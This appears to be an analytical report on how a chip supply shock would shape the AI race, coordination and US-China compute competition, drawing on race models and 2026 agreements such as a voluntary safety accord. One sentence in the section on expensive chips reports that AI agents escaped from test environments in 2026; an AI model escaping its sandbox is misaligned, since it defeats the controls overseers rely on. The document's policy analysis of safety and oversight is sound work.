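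These percentages are illustrative, since Gan chose the inputs to fit a scenario. The model also exaggerates the response to a shock, because it leaves out the revenue that real developers need and would lose by abandoning their customers.

The equations also suggest that a company would lose more by holding back alone during a shortage. With compute growing, a company that halves its research share arrives only four months later, because it has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages. With no new chips, it arrives 13 months later, and its odds against each rival fall by more than 60% instead of about a quarter.

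### Fewer rivals and easier counting

A shortage could help by reducing the number of competitors. Some developers would no longer have enough compute to train frontier models, and those that already owned or controlled many accelerators would gain an advantage. In the frozen version of Gan's model, having two companies instead of three lowers the chance of catastrophe from 77% to 67%. Two or three companies would also find it easier to negotiate than six would.

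However, the companies that lost ground might take more risks before they gave up. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a race game in which they chose between safe and unsafe development. Players who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and players also responded to their opponents' previous choices. A game is weak evidence about how a company's board would behave, but a shock could put several developers behind at once.

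A supply shock would make rivals' compute easier to count. When the world's stock of accelerators grows 2.6-fold a year, more than 60% of them are less than a year old, so any inventory is soon out of date. During a shortage, an inventory would stay nearly correct, and inspectors would mainly have to record chips that moved or failed.

Developers might also worry less about a rival suddenly overtaking them, since nobody could triple their compute by opening a new data centre. They would still have to worry about a rival finding a better algorithm, which inspectors could not detect by counting chips.

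*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies when two profit-seeking firms would slow down voluntarily. Each firm continuously chooses how fast to develop its capabilities, while safety research advances independently at a steady pace. Once the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of disaster that does not fall as the gap widens. The firms race if this risk is low, but if it is high, the leader pauses until safety or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can persist, because each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

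In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress makes pacing more likely. A chip shortage could have a similar effect if it slowed capabilities more than safety research. But firms would also wait longer for the profits from each advance, which would favour racing in the same way that impatience does. Fudenberg and Koh find that even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can develop, each firm can end up racing because it expects the other to. A shortage might therefore make mutual restraint possible without giving either firm a reason to expect the other to hold back.

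### Hoarding and secrecy

Scarcity also gives companies and governments reasons to hoard chips. A company that doubted it could buy accelerators next year would keep more than it needed now. Governments might build reserves for their armed forces and intelligence agencies. Chips stored in warehouses are harder to find than chips in a large data centre, so hoarding would make an inventory of chips less reliable.

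A government could go further and take control of the compute in its territory. That would reduce the number of teams, perhaps to one in each country, but the remaining teams would be states. In the version of Armstrong and colleagues' model where every team's capabilities are public, replacing five teams with an enmity of 0.5 with two teams with an enmity of 1 leaves the chance of disaster at 67%, because the increase in hostility cancels the benefit of having fewer teams.

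Developers would probably also become more secretive. If everyone had a fixed number of chips, better algorithms would be the main way to get ahead, and companies would guard them more closely. They might also keep their best models for internal research, since serving customers uses scarce compute. Fudenberg and Koh find that a longer gap between building a capability and deploying it makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices.

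This seems to conflict with the earlier result that ignorance makes a race safer. But in Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety level once and cannot make a deal, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms watch each other and respond. Rivals trying to agree on a slower pace are closer to the second situation. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can get in the way of building trust. In Gan's model, companies that immediately published all their findings would slow to the same pace as under a common rule, because none of them could get ahead.

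Expensive chips might also make developers less willing to spend compute on safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models competing developers who buy compute for both performance and safety. When the developers are identical, a higher price makes a safe outcome more likely if performance outpaces safety as they scale up, and less likely if safety keeps up. AI agents escaped from test environments in 2026, which suggests that performance has been outpacing safety. If so, more expensive compute would make a safe outcome more likely. But the model describes a change in price, and OpenAI's safety teams had trouble getting compute even when the company's total supply was growing quickly.

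### Restraint that nobody chose

An agreed pause can build trust because a company or country that could move faster chooses not to, which tells its rivals something about its intentions. After a chip supply shock, a developer may be unable to train a larger model because it lacks the chips, so its rivals learn nothing about whether it would keep a promise once supply returns.

Negotiators also have to build ways to check on each other, such as the inspections in the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose or the audited compute logs in Larsen and Dean's plan. Larsen and Dean think the year gained by their cap would be too little by itself, so they want governments to use it to set up something more durable. The logs and auditors would already be working by then, whereas after a shortage of the same length, governments would have to build such checks from scratch.

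Firms' ability to check whether their rivals have stopped matters most when the danger is greatest. In the model in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk of disaster want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. If they cannot observe each other well, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each firm holds out in the hope that the other will stop first. A chip shortage would slow both firms, but neither would learn from it whether the other planned to stop.

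Negotiations could become harder as new supply approached. A government that expected to receive more of the first new chips would have a reason to delay signing until they arrived, while one that expected fewer would want limits at once. Talks would be most likely to succeed early in the shortage, when neither side knew how the recovery would go, but officials would also be busiest with the economic damage then.

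### An earthquake or a war

If an earthquake stopped Taiwan's fabs, no government would be to blame. The United States and China would both want production to resume, and any talks already under way could continue. The two governments had had some contact about AI by May 2026. *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support* (Salvador, 2026), an article from an advocacy group that supports the president, reports that Trump said he and Xi Jinping had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails" on AI. But the two governments could still quarrel over the remaining chips, and the United States might tighten its export controls to protect its own supply.

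The politics would be much worse after a war over Taiwan. Each government would see the other's AI as a weapon, and it is hard to imagine either one admitting foreign inspectors to data centres that served its armed forces. Enmity could even rise above 1 on the scale Armstrong and colleagues use, which means a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's victory. Their model leaves out this case. Countries sometimes cooperate on arms control after a frightening crisis, so a war that ended quickly might make both sides more cautious, but that would probably take years, and chip supply could recover first.

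A disruption with an unclear cause could resemble either an accident or an attack. If fabs failed and officials suspected sabotage, they might act as they would after an attack, even if the cause was an accident.

### Would a frozen lead calm or alarm the rivals?

The United States has far more AI compute than China. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for Forethought, Parrack (2026) puts the ratio at about nine to one and argues that this advantage is worth more than a lead of a few months in research. Freedom Frequency's *America and China* gives a ratio of about seven to one and an American lead of six to nine months in models.

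Parrack uses the compute advantage to argue that the United States can slow down without falling behind. A leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart. Research cannot be divided perfectly among more chips, so the American developer's research is only about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. It could still match its rival's pace with part of its compute and use the rest for safety and security.

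The United States' advantage in running AI would be even larger. Suppose the United States has nine units of compute and China has one. If China put half a unit into research and the United States matched it, the United States would have 8.5 units left for other uses and China would have 0.5, a ratio of 17 to one.

On this view, a shock that froze both countries' compute would give American leaders a reason to relax, because China could not catch up by buying or making more chips. In a post about AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic makes the related argument that the United States is most likely to succeed in engaging China on safety if it has defended its compute advantage. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it competes with Chinese developers.

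The ratio might not stay frozen. American developers depend on Taiwan, while China also makes some accelerators in its own less advanced fabs. If the American stock stopped growing and China's grew by half each year, a ratio of nine to one would fall to six to one after one year and to less than three to one after three years. The leading American developer's 3.5-fold advantage over its Chinese counterpart would almost disappear over the same three years. American leaders who saw this would be more likely to speed up than to relax.

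A country's total compute may also matter less than how much of it can go to one project. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China does not need parity if it can give one developer enough chips. With a tenth of the world's roughly 50 million H100 equivalents, China would have about five million. A frontier training run at the end of 2026 would need about two million for three months, so China could match it by using 40% of its stock. CSIS expects this to become harder as training runs grow to need millions of chips. A freeze would slow that growth, so China could match frontier runs for longer.

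Slower American progress could also hurt China. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that it leaves Chinese companies with weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. This applies whether the slowdown is deliberate or caused by a chip shortage, and it would partly offset any gain in China's share of compute.

Chinese leaders would probably find a frozen nine-to-one ratio alarming. They would be unlikely to close the gap by ordinary means, and they could not be sure that the United States would use its advantage to improve safety. A government that expected to lose might consider attacking its rival's data centres. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, making compute cheaper for only one of two players can at first make a safe outcome less likely. A safe outcome becomes almost certain only when that player's compute is nearly free.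 A nine-to-one lead is large, but Chinese developers are close enough in capability that they have not dropped out of the race.

A frozen lead would therefore help most if the United States openly used it for safety and offered China something in return, such as a limit on US research compute. Otherwise, Chinese leaders could take more risks in response to the same numbers US leaders found reassuring.

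### Would the coordination efforts of 2026 survive a shock?

Many people inside the industry want a way out of the race. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July open letter from employees of frontier AI companies, states that every company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone. Its signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed partly because the letter helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. Such common knowledge could affect whether firms race or pace in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range of risk, where either behavior can sustain itself.

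Companies have also made promises to the American government. On 29 September executives from Nvidia and five AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he published on his Truth Social network. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

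- Companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees all of this work.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, although it mentions that laws might eventually make sense. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and Amodei called it only "a start". Basu sums up its terms as pressing ahead while companies police themselves.

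The accord does not limit how fast companies develop AI, and Gan argues that it will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much from speeding up. The accord's audits could make development safer if they led companies to put more effort into safety. In the model, requiring every company to spend 25% rather than 5% of its compute on safety lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%, even though the companies respond by racing faster. The accord does not require companies to spend any set share of compute on safety, and they would find such a requirement much harder to accept during a shortage.

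The accord could still be useful after a shock. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, so the leading American developers and their main chip supplier would already have a place to discuss how to share scarce compute. The outside auditors could also count accelerators. But no Chinese company signed, and the accord does not penalize companies that break their promises.

The effect of a shock on the race may depend on whether arrangements for monitoring compute already exist. If companies were already publishing audited compute figures, and American and Chinese inspectors had some experience working together, a shortage would make the inspectors' job easier because they would have fewer new chips to track. In December 2026 the two countries had no such inspections. A shock at that point would leave each side guessing about the other's chips and plans, and both would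 have reason to prepare for the next race while they waited for supply to return.
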